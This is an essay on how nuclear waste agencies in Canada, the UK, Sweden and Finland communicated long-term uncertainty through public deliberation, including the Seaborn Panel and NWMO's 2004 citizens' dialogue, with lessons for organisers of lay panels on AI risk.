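# How nuclear waste programmes explained long-term uncertainty to the public, and what this offers deliberation on AI risk

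## Why nuclear waste agencies turned to public deliberation

Nuclear waste programmes are national efforts to store and eventually dispose of the radioactive material left by power reactors. Some of that material stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, and nobody can run a trial that long before deciding what to do with it. Canada, the United Kingdom, Sweden and Finland have each had to present the problem to people without scientific training, including residents near possible sites, panel members and speakers at hearings. Some of this work took the form of public deliberation, in which lay participants study evidence, question experts and reason with one another before giving a judgment. Organisers of lay panels on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) must also explain a possible disaster that has no precedent and on which qualified experts disagree, and they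 can examine several decades of practice in the waste programmes.

The waste agencies turned to public deliberation only after a more private way of working had failed, and it failed partly because of the hazard itself.

### The hazard and the repository

A power reactor runs on uranium, usually in ceramic pellets stacked inside metal tubes. After a few years, operators remove the fuel, which is then called used fuel, or spent fuel. It is far more radioactive than when it went in, because some uranium atoms have split into lighter atoms such as caesium-137 and others have absorbed neutrons and turned into plutonium.

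A radioactive substance's half-life is the time in which half of its atoms decay. After ten half-lives, about a thousandth of the substance is left. That takes about 300 years for caesium-137, which has a half-life of about 30 years, and about 240,000 years for plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years. In the early centuries, the main danger is penetrating radiation, which would kill an unshielded person beside recently discharged fuel within minutes. Later, the danger comes mostly from swallowing or inhaling the material, so repository engineers worry a lot about groundwater, the most likely route from a deep tunnel back to the surface.

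Governments considered alternatives to burial in deep rock. In Canada, a group of experts led by Kenneth Hare considered ice sheets, outer space and the sea floor in 1977 before recommending burial in geological formations (Environmental Assessment Panel, 1998). An appendix to a British consultation paper, *MRWS Proposals September 2001* (2001), still had entries for space, ice sheets and subduction zones, where one plate of the earth's crust slides beneath another.

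The Canadian panel reviewed a design from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. The design shows how several barriers work together. AECL proposed containers designed to last at least 500 years, placed in rooms or boreholes 500 to 1,000 metres down in the hard rock of the Canadian Shield. Workers would pack a buffer of protective material around each container, then backfill the rooms and seal every tunnel, shaft and exploration borehole. After that the facility would be "passively safe", meaning its long-term safety would not depend on anyone looking after it.

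The half-lives indicate what each barrier has to do. After 500 years, caesium-137 falls to about a hundred-thousandth of its starting amount, but nearly 99 per cent of the plutonium-239 remains. A container that lasted only its minimum design life would hold the caesium until almost all of it had decayed. The design depends on the buffer, the seals, the rock and the fuel's slow dissolution to contain the plutonium after that.

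Finland and Sweden rely more heavily on the container. Posiva, the Finnish implementer (the body that plans and builds a repository), will seal its fuel in iron-and-copper canisters and place them in tunnels 400 to 450 metres underground, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). Its Swedish counterpart, SKB, plans to bury about 12,000 tonnes of fuel in some 6,000 canisters at a depth of around 500 metres. The rock there is 1.9 billion years old, according to SKB's *Construction begins on Swedish Spent Fuel Repository*.

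### Four kinds of not knowing

Different kinds of doubt about a repository call for different explanations. Risk, in the narrow sense, means that people know what can go wrong and how often it does. For example, a company that seals 6,000 nearly identical canisters can test a sample of the welds and calculate a failure rate. Few other questions about a repository are this easy to answer.

Technical uncertainty is the uncertainty one group of experts states about its own estimate, usually as a range or margin of error. Nuclear Waste Services (NWS), the British implementer, needs to know how fuel from the country's advanced gas-cooled reactors would behave if groundwater reached it in the distant future. The Research Support Office's *Research visits* describes experiments at Studsvik in Sweden, where scientists keep the fuel in contact with water for about a year. Because the repository has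 to work for tens to hundreds of thousands of years, even careful experiments require extrapolation, and the margin of error should widen with the length of time they extrapolate over.

Expert disagreement is a conflict between qualified people over a fact, a model or a conclusion. Energy Monitor reported that MKG, a Swedish non-governmental organisation, had appealed for more safety assessments of SKB's repository. MKG cited research from Sweden's Royal Institute of Technology on possible corrosion of the copper canisters, and SKB rejects the conclusion that this makes them unsafe. The two sides disagree about the chemistry used to produce SKB's figure, so a wider error margin on that figure would not capture the dispute.

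Ignorance means that people cannot even list the possibilities. Nobody can predict what the inhabitants of western Finland will know, want or dig for in 50,000 years. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that Posiva must specify and store essential data so that the Finnish state has them after the repository closes. This is a sensible precaution, but records are unlikely to survive for more than a small fraction of those 50,000 years.

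In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, uses a broader notion, deep uncertainty, in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. This definition also covers disagreement among the parties to a decision, so a problem can remain deeply uncertain when engineers are confident in their model but the people who must live with the result reject it.

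In *Keep it complex* (2010), Andy Stirling, a British scholar of science policy, distinguished four conditions by how firmly people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under risk, both are firmly known, and under ignorance, neither is. Under uncertainty, people know the outcomes but not their probabilities, and under ambiguity, they disagree about what the outcomes are or mean. Stirling complained that advisers come under pressure to treat the other three conditions as risk, because a single number is easier to act on.

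### Choosing first and defending afterwards

In the 1970s and 1980s, nuclear waste planners mostly left siting to specialists, who compared rock formations, chose a site or shortlist among themselves, announced it and then answered objections. Critics came to call this "decide, announce, defend". The approach had some logic. If safety is a property of rock and metal, geologists and engineers are the people to judge it, and early publicity only alarms residents of places that may soon be ruled out. Planners were also confident. According to the Environmental Assessment Panel's history, the 1978 Canadian schedule called for selecting a site in 1983 and operating a full-scale facility by 2000.

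Sweden's nuclear industry met early opposition when it sent teams to drill into the bedrock in various parts of the country and residents came out to stop them. At Kynnefjäll, in the west, local people set up a watch in 1980 and kept it going for almost twenty years. SKB now admits the industry's mistake, and did so in September 2026 to members of the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM), which advises the British government. *CoRWM visit to Sweden's radioactive waste facilities* (2026) reports SKB's account that, by the late 1980s, the industry had established that there was suitable rock everywhere but had not yet learned that "you can't just turn up with a digger".

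If suitable rock is everywhere, geology gives no reason to choose one municipality over another, so the choice depends on who is willing. SKB therefore changed its opening question. In 1992 it invited every Swedish local authority to take part in site selection, according to *NWS employees visit nuclear waste facilities in Sweden during international learning trip*, a blog post from Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority. CoRWM reported that SKB asked only whether people would be interested in finding out how a repository could affect their municipality, and that eight municipalities expressed an interest. SKB then paid for detailed social and economic surveys of each candidate.

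This is an implementer's own account of what it learned, given to guests long after the events. The protests and the change of method did happen, but the account is not evidence that the new method produced the eventual consent. Forsmark, which SKB selected in 2009, was already a nuclear site and had housed a repository for short-lived waste since 1988. Jobs and familiarity with the nuclear industry may have mattered as much to residents as being asked politely.

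In Britain the old approach failed at a planning inquiry. Nirex, the industry's waste company, wanted to bury intermediate-level waste, which is less radioactive than used fuel but still long-lived. It compared several sites and chose land near the Sellafield nuclear complex in Cumbria, but did not publish the full list of sites until 2005. It then proposed an underground laboratory, the Rock Characterisation Facility, to study the rock before anyone committed to a repository. Cumbria County Council refused permission, Nirex appealed, and objectors brought their own geologists and hydrologists to the public inquiry that followed. In March 1997 the environment secretary, John Gummer, upheld the refusal. His reasons included the effect on the landscape, scientific uncertainties, and technical deficiencies in Nirex's proposals.

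Nirex could fairly argue that scientific uncertainty was an odd reason to refuse a laboratory meant to reduce it. Objectors answered that the laboratory made sense only as the first stage of a repository on the same site, and that Nirex had not shown the site to be a good choice. This was hard to rebut because the shortlist was secret, so Nirex could not point to a comparison of sites that the public had seen.

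Two years later, fifteen lay people considered the wider subject at a consensus conference, a format in which a small citizens' panel questions experts and then writes its own report. According to the trade journal NEI Magazine, their report noted that Nirex had spent £450 million on deep disposal and had been "fruitless" in its efforts to get permission for further research. The magazine was most struck that people without years of training had understood the issues and reached constructive conclusions after a few days' study. One panel of fifteen is weak evidence about a whole country, but it does count against the belief that the subject was too hard for the public, which had been a main excuse for keeping siting private. The government's 2001 consultation paper included the panel's conclusions in an appendix and devoted a section to "generating public debate".

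### The Seaborn Panel

Canada provides the best-documented case of how a technically respectable plan can fail, because it put the plan through public review before choosing any site. In 1981 the federal and Ontario governments had agreed not to select a site until full public hearings were held and both governments had approved AECL's concept. In October 1989 the federal environment minister appointed an independent panel under Blair Seaborn, a former diplomat and senior civil servant. It began with seven members, and an eighth, from the Aboriginal community, joined in 1991. A group of fifteen independent scientists examined the technical case for the panel.

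The panel consulted in 14 communities about what AECL's environmental impact statement should cover. AECL delivered the statement in October 1994 with nine supporting volumes, and the public had nine months to read it. The panel then held thirteen weeks of hearings in 16 communities between March 1996 and March 1997, with 531 registered speakers and 536 written submissions. By then AECL had spent $575 million on the research. The review cost another $7 million, according to Southam News' *Geologic Disposal Not Acceptable to Public* (1998).

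The panel concluded that, from a technical perspective, the safety of the concept had "on balance" been adequately demonstrated "for a conceptual stage of development", but that from a social perspective it had not. It also found that broad public support had not been demonstrated, so the concept in its current form was not acceptable as Canada's approach. The technical finding fell far short of what a licence for an actual facility at a specific site would require. The finding on public support did not establish that the public opposed the concept. The speakers had chosen to attend, so their number is weak evidence of what most Canadians thought.

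Seaborn (1998) explained the split later that year to an audience of nuclear engineers. *Insights from the Panel Review Process* describes two groups who had heard the same evidence and drawn opposite conclusions. People with a technical perspective saw detailed criticism by other scientists as ordinary peer review and no reason to stop. Others thought that if reputable scientists had found serious shortcomings, the concept was fatally flawed and should be abandoned. A very low probability of disaster reassured the technical group, who were also comfortable with computer models of the far future. People with a social perspective gave more weight to how bad and how irreversible the outcome might be, and they doubted that any model could predict events thousands of years ahead.

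Doubt about a model is a legitimate reason to discount the low probability it produces, so this was not simply a dispute between expertise and anxiety. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model puts the chance of a serious leak at one in a million, but there is a one per cent chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the chance of a leak is one in ten. The overall chance is then about one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt about the model. The engineers reply that the one per cent and the one in ten are themselves guesses, and that several independent barriers guard against just this kind of error. The calculation cannot settle who is right, but it shows why repeating the one-in-a-million figure would not have persuaded the sceptics.

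The groups also differed over passive safety. AECL presented it as a strength that a sealed repository needs no caretakers. Many participants trusted human institutions more than an unattended technical system, and they were uneasy about a vault without indefinite monitoring, from which the waste would be hard to recover. This reflected a disagreement about fairness to descendants. The generation that enjoyed the electricity arguably owes its successors a finished job, but one could also argue that sealing the vault takes away their chance to decide for themselves, perhaps with better knowledge. So the parties disagreed about the models, the probabilities and the value of the outcomes, which are the three elements of deep uncertainty.

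Some of the opposition had little to do with the repository's geology or engineering. Seaborn drew on Peter Sandman, a risk communication specialist at Rutgers University, who held that the public's sense of risk combines hazard (probability multiplied by consequence) with what he called outrage. People worry less about a risk when they accept it voluntarily, they receive a proportionate share of the benefits and the people managing it are responsive. The Canadian review did badly on such counts. Its terms of reference excluded energy policy, so participants could discuss the waste but not whether to keep producing it. A promised parallel review of electricity generation never took place. Because no site had been proposed, some suspected that the government secretly had one in mind. Others feared that it would later use approval in principle to dismiss objections from whichever community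 it chose.

Participants also had only one proposal to consider. Seaborn told the engineers that a choice of one option "is not a choice". The panel wanted a new agency, independent of AECL and the electricity companies, to compare a modified version of AECL's design with indefinite storage at the reactors and with a central store. It wanted the search for a site to wait until that work had won broad support. Seaborn estimated that this would take about two years, and that finding a region and a willing host would take about twenty more.

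Better meetings alone would not have saved the plan. The panel tried round-table discussions in its first phase of hearings, but Seaborn conceded that they did little to overcome the polarisation. Talks by outside specialists in subjects such as ethics and hazardous waste worked much better, because they helped everyone focus on the essentials.

### The four programmes in late 2026

In October 2026, Finland's government granted Posiva the world's first operating licence for a used fuel repository, 22 years after construction began on the site (AFP, *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository*, eNCA, 2026). The Finnish regulator, STUK, must still inspect the plant before Posiva can put any fuel underground, and the company has given no start date.

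In Sweden, SKB began surface work at Forsmark in January 2025. *Aktuellt i slutförvarsfrågan* (2026), a progress report from the host municipality, Östhammars kommun, stated in June that SKB still needed the regulator's approval to excavate the rock. SKB expects the first deposit about ten years after that approval. The campaign group Milkas (2025) notes in a consultation response that affected municipalities can veto new nuclear facilities.

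Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) began looking for a site in 2010 and now plans to build near the township of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation in north-western Ontario. The federal government may designate the $26-billion scheme a project of national interest, which could streamline its approvals (Law, 2026, *Canada issues notice about nuclear waste repository as possible national interest project*, CBC News). The council of the nearby city of Dryden voted in October to ask the government to refuse that status (American Nuclear Society, 2026, *Canada: City opposes deep repository designation*). The siting process rests on the consent of host communities, so Dryden's position as a neighbour is unclear.

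The United Kingdom has no repository for used fuel. After visiting the Sizewell power stations, CoRWM (2026) stressed in June that plans for closing such sites should allow for transport to a future disposal facility. Scotland has a separate policy of storing and disposing of waste near the surface, close to the sites that produce it.

| Country | Implementer | Main regulator | Who could say no | Status in late 2026 |
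|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | NWMO | Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission | Prospective host communities, before agreeing; regulator and federal government | Site chosen; federal assessment under way |
| United Kingdom | NWS | Office for Nuclear Regulation; Environment Agency in England | Prospective host communities, up to a final test of public support; regulators and ministers | No repository; used fuel in interim storage |
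| Sweden | SKB | Swedish Radiation Safety Authority | Host municipality; environmental court, regulator and government | Surface works under way; excavation awaits approval |
| Finland | Posiva | STUK | Host municipality; parliament, regulator and government | Operating licence granted; final inspection pending |

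## Setting the question: Canada's national dialogue and its staged plan

The Canadian government responded to the Seaborn Panel with the Nuclear Fuel Waste Act, which came into force in November 2002. The Act required the main owners of used fuel (Ontario Power Generation, Hydro-Québec and New Brunswick Power) to set up and pay for NWMO, although the panel had wanted an independent agency. NWMO had three years to study the alternatives and recommend one. The federal government would then choose one, and NWMO would build it.

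The Act also required the study to include at least one approach based solely on each of three methods: deep disposal in the Canadian Shield, following AECL's concept but taking account of the panel's views; storage at the reactor sites; and storage at one central site, above or below ground. NWMO could add approaches that combined these methods, and it eventually did. It also had to consult the public, and Aboriginal peoples in particular, on each approach.

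NWMO first asked Canadians what they valued, then had specialists judge how well each of the three methods served those values, rather than asking lay people to pick a method. This order made sense because the Seaborn Panel had complained that nobody had an ethical and social framework for comparing the options, and because a day's study does not qualify anyone to judge rock chemistry. The drawback is that somebody must later turn the values into a technical recommendation, and in Canada NWMO did that.

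### The 2004 citizens' dialogue

NWMO commissioned and paid for the main dialogue, and Canadian Policy Research Networks (CPRN), a non-profit think tank in Ottawa, ran it between January and March 2004. *Responsible Action* (Watling, Maxwell and colleagues, 2004) gives a full account. A polling firm called 9,686 people and asked them about nuclear energy, so that the groups would not consist mostly of people with strong views for or against it. In total, 462 people took part, in groups of about forty, in twelve cities from Halifax to Vancouver. Five of the sessions were in Ontario, which produces 91 per cent of Canada's used fuel. Each participant spent nine hours at a session on a Saturday or Sunday.

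Watling and colleagues think it reasonable to conclude that the participants generally reflected the views of the wider population. That is a bit generous. Fewer than one in twenty of the people called attended a session. Men made up 57 per cent of participants, rural residents 10 per cent (against 22 per cent of Canadians), and people who had not finished high school about 6 per cent (against 23 per cent of Canadians aged 25 to 64). About 56 per cent of participants supported nuclear energy, compared with 48 per cent in a national poll a few months earlier. The participants were still a much better cross-section than the self-selected speakers at the Seaborn hearings, but they leaned towards educated, urban and mildly pro-nuclear Canadians.

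A joint CPRN and NWMO team wrote the workbook that each participant received. Four outside reviewers, including Blair Seaborn, and a workshop of independent experts checked it for balance. The workbook gave basic facts and four scenarios, each presenting a view that some part of society might hold, with arguments for and against it.

Two scenarios dealt with fairness between generations. The argument in "Use the knowledge we have today" was that scientists know enough for a decision now, and that the people who benefit from nuclear power should leave as little as possible for their descendants to do. The argument in "Choice for future generations" was that existing stores are safe for many years, that much is still unknown, and that the present generation should develop the knowledge and institutions for a better decision later. The other two scenarios dealt with trust. One emphasised the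 role of governments, which own and regulate the power companies, and the other emphasised affected communities and civil society, including a community's right to refuse a facility.

Participants also encountered the limits of scientific knowledge in the scenarios. Whether scientists know enough to build a repository is partly a factual question, and scientists had disagreed about it in front of the Seaborn Panel. The scenarios presented it as a difference in outlook between people who want to act and people who want to wait. This made the question easy to discuss, but participants could finish the exercise knowing that people disagree without knowing what they disagree about.

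Two facilitators started the day by going through the facts and showing a short NWMO video. Participants then asked questions, and the facilitators referred to CPRN and NWMO any technical ones they could not answer. After three sessions, CPRN adjusted this part of the day because the questions were pulling the discussion away from values. Participants introduced themselves, each naming a concern, and rated the four scenarios from 1 (totally unfavourable) to 7 (totally favourable).

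Small groups without a facilitator then discussed what characteristics they most wanted in a long-term approach. They reported to the full group, which looked for common ground with the facilitators' help. In the afternoon they repeated the procedure with the harder question of what choices they were prepared to make to achieve such an approach. At the end they rated the scenarios again, this time with space to attach conditions, and rated the vision their own session had produced. In the table, scores of 5, 6 and 7 count as favourable.

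| What participants rated | Favourable in the morning | Favourable at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Use the knowledge we have today | 43% | 66% |
| Choice for future generations | 68% | 69% |
| Role of governments | 62% | 67% |
| Role of affected communities and civil society | 76% | 72% |
| Their own session's vision | – | 77% |

The afternoon questionnaire let participants attach conditions to their ratings, which the morning one did not, so the rise from 43 to 66 per cent may only partly reflect people changing their minds after a day of reasoning. A participant who disliked "use the knowledge we have today" in the morning, because it sounded like sealing the waste away for good, could support it in the afternoon by writing "provided that later generations can get at it". About three-quarters of participants attached at least one condition. Of the 390 conditions they placed on acting now,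 37 per cent were for flexibility or access to the fuel and 33 per cent were for investment in research. Watling and colleagues attribute the rise in support for both scenarios about generations to these conditions. CPRN had no comparison group that filled in both questionnaires without the discussion, which would have shown how much the deliberation added.

The 77 per cent figure comes from participants rating the vision of their own session. CPRN compiled the eleven-point "citizens' scenario" it published from elements that had come up in at least seven of the twelve sessions, so nobody voted on that exact list.

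The agreement between sessions is stronger evidence, because twelve separate groups reached it. All twelve wanted this generation to take responsibility now, leave the fuel accessible and pay for research into better methods. They all also wanted the government to consult citizens and experts before deciding, and they wanted an independent watchdog with citizens among its members. Many participants were angry to learn that Canada had built its reactors about thirty years earlier with no long-term plan for the waste. Many also doubted that any community would volunteer to host a facility, and if none did, they expected the federal government to choose one.

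### Scenarios out to 10,000 years

NWMO had already tried a different way of considering the distant future. Between June and November 2003, it brought together people from uranium and power companies, environmental groups, churches, universities and First Nations organisations for four workshops. Global Business Network's *Looking Forward to Learn* (2003), a report by the consultancy that ran the exercise, counts 26 team members. Hodge (2005), in *Addressing the Long Time Horizon for Managing Used Nuclear Fuel*, gives 33, the number of names on the full participant list, which includes facilitators and NWMO staff. The participants were informed and had positions in the debate, so the exercise shows what stakeholders could do with such a long horizon but provides little evidence about lay people.

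The team listed about 180 factors that might affect the outcome, scored them for importance and uncertainty, and reduced them to two: how large the waste problem would be, and how well society and the environment would be doing. Combining these gave four stories about the next 25 years. In "Murphy's World", Canada agrees to manage other countries' plutonium just before terrorism makes the job far more expensive. The method worked less well the further ahead the team looked, as the table shows.

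| Horizon | Why NWMO chose it | What the team produced |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | Ordinary projections still have some value | Four detailed stories |
| 175 years | Seven generations, an Indigenous measure of responsibility; also roughly the time needed to site, build, fill and close a repository | Twelve brief scenarios |
| 500 years | About the limit of what people can consider | Sixteen sketches of end states, with no story leading to them |
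| 10,000 years | Engineers sometimes use it as a design horizon | About seventy one-line "what ifs" |

The "what ifs" included an ice age, a return to hunting and gathering, telepathy and the loss of all knowledge of history. Global Business Network used a cone that widens steadily into the future to explain why the scenarios shrank from stories to one-liners. After seven generations the cone's circular end is seven times as wide as after one, so its area is 49 times as large. After twenty generations the area is 400 times as large, and by the same rule it would be 160,000 times as large after 400 generations. The numbers are illustrative rather than measured, but the cone gives a lay person a reason to treat a forecast for 10,000 years differently from one for 25. The consultants added that 10,000 years out "we don't even know the names of the variables".

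Some of those involved doubted that the longest horizon was useful. Stewart Brand, a founder of the consultancy who had written a book about thinking 10,000 years ahead, wondered whether looking that far ahead was a mistake if the aim was to get something done. The exercise still produced about 65 questions to ask about any plan, such as whether it assumes a stable society, whether it uses rare metals that might become impossible to obtain, and whether its funding depends on continued production of nuclear power. People can answer questions like these without knowing what will happen.

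NWMO then used the scenarios to test the three methods in the Act. *An Assessment Method for Long-term Management of Canada's Used Nuclear Fuel* (Leiss, 2005) describes how NWMO assembled a nine-member team in early 2004. The team had already scored the methods against a set of objectives and reported the results in NWMO's *Assessing the Options*. It now scored them again under three of the 175-year futures. According to Hodge, the deep repository did significantly better than either kind of storage in the two bleak futures, where society breaks down or lives under constant threat. In the optimistic future, the three methods scored about the same, and storage at the reactors did slightly better if today's producers had set aside enough money to look after the fuel forever.

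This is a sensible way to choose under deep uncertainty, because it looks for an option that does tolerably well in most futures without needing the probability of each one. The result still depends on which futures the team tested, and two of the three were bleak. The social breakdown that made storage score badly is also a risk for the deep repository plan NWMO eventually recommended, because the fuel would first stay in storage for decades.

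### Ethicists and Indigenous organisations

NWMO set up an ethics roundtable in 2003 to supply the framework that the Seaborn Panel had found missing. Its members included Georges Erasmus, an Aboriginal leader, David MacDonald, a church minister and former cabinet minister, and Andrew Brook, a philosopher who had worked on nuclear waste for thirty years, according to NWMO's *Round Table on Ethics*. In *Ethical and Social Framework*, Brook, Cragg and colleagues (2005) recommended that NWMO adopt and publish their framework and use it to guide its activities.

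The ethicists acknowledged the limits of their work. NWMO's *Roundtable on Ethics Meeting Notes* (2004) record that they had trouble explaining their framework to non-ethicists, including NWMO's own Advisory Council, and agreed to revise the unclear parts. In June 2005 they endorsed the draft recommendation on the basis of an overview. According to NWMO's *Roundtable on Ethics Meeting Notes* (2005), they added that they had not evaluated the recommendation in depth and so could not say definitively that it was the "least bad approach" or ethically sound in its entirety. An endorsement with this caveat is useful because readers can tell how closely the recommendation was examined.

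According to NWMO, about 2,500 people took part in dialogues that Indigenous organisations designed and ran with its support. We can infer little from that total about what they thought, and the dialogues did not produce ratings comparable with CPRN's. The clearest trace of Indigenous thinking in the technical work is the seven-generation horizon. Many on the scenario team liked a rolling version, in which each generation plans for seven generations ahead and the next one, with six still to go, corrects its mistakes. This gives people a rule for acting when they cannot foresee the whole course of the problem. It also assumes that every generation will take up the work, and several of the team's own scenarios suggested that one might not.

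### Adaptive Phased Management

NWMO's *Choosing a Way Forward*, issued as a draft in May 2005 and as a final report that November, added a fourth option, Adaptive Phased Management, to the three in the Act. The plan ends with a deep repository, and it is new in how slowly and conditionally Canada would proceed.

For about the first thirty years, the fuel stays at the reactors. NWMO looks for an informed and willing host community, studies the rock there and prepares an underground laboratory. It must also decide with the host and the regulator whether to build a shallow underground store at the same site.

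Over roughly the next thirty years, scientists use the laboratory to test the repository design in the actual rock. If the shallow store has been built, the fuel can move there in the meantime; otherwise it stays at the reactors. This stage ends with a decision on when to build the deep repository.

After about sixty years, workers start placing the fuel in the repository. They monitor it and keep it retrievable. A later generation decides when it is confident enough to backfill the tunnels and seal the shafts, and what monitoring should continue afterwards.

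When NWMO announced the draft plan, it estimated the cost at $24.4 billion and said the fuel's owners had begun paying into trust funds to cover it. The government chose the plan in June 2007, according to NWMO's *Selecting Canada's plan for used nuclear fuel*. The schedule has since changed. NucNet reports that NWMO now expects the project to last about 160 years, with about ten years of construction, operation from the 2040s and decades of monitoring after that.

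The word "adaptive" refers to the theory of adaptive management. Kai Lee, an environmental scholar who wrote a background paper for NWMO, explained in an online discussion published by CRC Research (2004) that adaptive management means trying to learn from experience while a long process is under way. Different parts of the plan address different kinds of doubt. The underground laboratory reduces technical uncertainty about a particular rock before anyone places fuel in it. Keeping the fuel accessible guards against ignorance, since nobody can list what scientists will discover in the next century. Leaving the date of closure open responds to the disagreement at the Seaborn hearings over leaving a vault unmonitored.

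A few decades of monitoring can show whether the rock is heating as expected and how fast water seeps in, but any judgement about whether a canister will hold after 50,000 years rests on extrapolation, however long the tunnels stay open. Organisers who tell the public that a plan will "adapt to new knowledge" should also say which knowledge is likely to arrive in time.

The plan fits the conclusion of the citizens' dialogue that Canada should act now but leave the fuel accessible, though it is less clear that the dialogue led to the plan. CPRN had deliberately not asked participants to compare technical methods. A well-funded central store with a research programme would also have met most of their conditions, and some of them objected to burial itself. One in Thunder Bay wanted the waste "in sight, in mind, being dealt with", and one in Vancouver insisted that "it's management, it's not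 disposal". NWMO's case against relying on storage was technical. In the executive summary of *Choosing a Way Forward*, NWMO expects storage to perform well for about 175 years, with substantial uncertainty after that. So participants' values ruled out some options, but the choice among the rest depended largely on expert judgment about the very long term.

### Retrievability and the burden on later generations

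Retrievability is the ability to take waste back out of a repository. Its supporters point out that engineers make mistakes, and a mistake is much easier to correct while the tunnels are open. The fuel may also become useful. Many participants in the dialogue hoped that scientists would find a way to extract more energy from it or make it less toxic. People who doubt the models of the far future also have less to fear from a decision they can reverse.

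An open repository needs guards, pumps and money. Thieves could get in, and so could water if people abandoned the site. Keeping it open also leaves later generations a job they never asked for, which burial was supposed to avoid. Thomas Berger, a former judge who reviewed the draft, called the approach sound in comments that NWMO (2005) published, and approved of letting future generations decide whether and when to close the repository for good. A critic could object to leaving them that decision.

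Money is the easiest burden to keep from later generations, since trust funds can make today's producers pay, provided that the estimates hold and no later government spends the funds on something else. Later generations will still have to watch the site and make the decision about closure, which will be hard if the evidence is mixed or the people whose jobs depend on the open site resist closing it. CPRN's participants accepted this openly. Watling and colleagues write that, in asking for future access, citizens "give notice to future generations" that they too must act responsibly. Future generations could not reply, and the closest thing to their view comes from the younger participants. At the end of the day's dialogue, 77 per cent of those under 35 favoured choice for future generations, compared with 61 per cent of those over 55.

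Whether the burden is fair depends a lot on how long it lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that a society has a one in a thousand chance each year of abandoning an open repository. The chance of abandonment is then about 10 per cent over a century and about 26 per cent over three centuries. Much of what monitoring can reveal should appear in the early decades, so the benefit of waiting levels off while the risk of abandonment keeps rising. On these assumptions, keeping access makes sense for some decades but is hard to justify for many centuries. The case for waiting is stronger if one expects a technical breakthrough and weaker if one expects wars. The scenario team was drawn to a compromise in which the fuel stays retrievable, but the repository is designed so that people can quickly turn it into permanent disposal if society starts to fail.

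Waiting without building anything puts a heavier burden on later generations. The containers at the reactor sites have a design life of at least fifty years, so an indefinite wait means replacing them repeatedly. Defending the plan in Parliament, Kenneth Nash of NWMO argued that even if some future industry recycled the fuel, high-level waste would remain and would need somewhere to go, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The objection about burdens therefore counts more against leaving the closure date completely open than against building in stages.

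### The future of nuclear power

Genevieve Fuji Johnson, a political scientist, and Darrin Durant, who studies science and public policy, are among the best-known academic critics of the NWMO study. Johnson examined it in *Deliberative Democracy for the Future* (2008), and she and Durant edited *Nuclear Waste Management in Canada* (2009). They object that the study kept the future of nuclear power off the agenda, although the lack of a plan for the waste had long been one of the main arguments against building reactors. If NWMO settled the waste question separately, the industry would no longer face that argument and would never have had to debate it. They also object that NWMO, which ran the consultation, belonged to the waste's owners and stood to build whatever plan was chosen.

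Much in NWMO's own records supports the complaint about the agenda. Participants discussed energy policy even though the workbook did not invite them to. In ten of the twelve sessions, the common ground included research on alternative energy sources to reduce dependence on nuclear power, or a comparison of the costs and benefits of different sources. Some participants said the dialogue's scope was too narrow, though few wanted to abandon nuclear power altogether. Some stakeholders on the scenario team would support a method of managing the waste only if there was a limit on how much more of it Canada would produce. The ethics roundtable warned in 2005 that people might take the report as a signal that nuclear power could now expand, and asked NWMO to say more strongly that it did not endorse expansion.

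NWMO replied that its mandate was to manage waste, and that the fuel already existed whatever Canada decided about reactors. In *Choosing a Way Forward*, it said it had made no judgment about the role of nuclear power, and that decisions about that role deserved their own assessment and public process. One person Global Business Network interviewed in 2003 feared that a national argument about nuclear energy would end in "paralysis" while the waste kept piling up.

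The reply works for the fuel that existed in 2005, but less well for fuel that nobody had made yet, because the amount of that fuel depended on the question NWMO had set aside. In 2004 CPRN expected Canada's reactors to produce 3.6 million bundles of fuel over their lifetimes. The repository that NWMO described in January 2026 would hold about 5.9 million, according to Link2Build's *NWMO releases initial description for nuclear fuel storage facility*. Most of the increase presumably comes from running reactors for longer. Those decisions may have been good, but the people who worked out in 2004 what Canada owed its descendants were considering considerably less fuel.

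Parliament is partly at fault for giving the job of running the process to the fuel's owners. NWMO did put some distance between itself and the results. It hired CPRN, which published the complaints along with the praise. An Advisory Council, which the Act required, set out four criteria for judging the study in January 2005, months before the draft appeared, and issued its *Final Report* (2005) that September. Elizabeth Dowdeswell, NWMO's president during the study, later described it in APS's *A Contract Between Science and Society* as an attempt to strike a bargain between science and society, and did not offer it as a model for other countries.

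Nothing in the record shows that NWMO steered citizens towards a repository, and CPRN did not ask them about one. NWMO had more influence over the steps before and after the dialogue. It helped to write the workbook, supplied the video and answered technical questions, and afterwards it decided what the values implied. By the summer of 2005 a single plan dominated the discussion. According to CRC Research's *Final Report*, a public online forum on the draft asked in what way, if any, Adaptive Phased Management was appropriate, and what concerns or improvements people had. The government was still going to choose among four approaches, but the public was asked about only one of them. This was uncomfortably close to offering a single option, which Seaborn had criticised in 1998.

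### What an organiser has to decide

Starting with values kept the dialogue from becoming a contest between technologies that people had only just heard of, but it also made the results vague. Everybody wants safety and responsibility, so agreeing on those values doesn't help people choose between two methods that are both presented as safe and responsible. An organiser can learn more by adding a case where two popular values conflict. CPRN's participants could support both acting now and leaving choices open for future generations, and most did. A question about how much extra risk of abandonment they would accept for another century of access would have been harder to answer and more useful to the engineers.

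The organiser must also decide how to handle a subject that the mandate excludes. Participants will probably raise it anyway if it bears on the answer, as participants in Canada did with energy policy. It is more honest to tell them at the start who excluded the subject and why, then record what they say about it and send that to whoever has the power to act. It may also help to ask for separate verdicts on existing waste and on waste that a future government might choose to create, because people can accept the least bad place for existing waste and still object to making more.

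Somebody has to answer factual questions during the day, and if the implementer does, participants cannot easily tell settled facts from contested ones. The online discussion of October 2004 brought together Lee, Leiss, Andy Stirling and Norman Rubin, a prominent critic of nuclear power. CPRN's programme had no such session, though a recorded exchange between two experts who disagreed would have taken twenty minutes.

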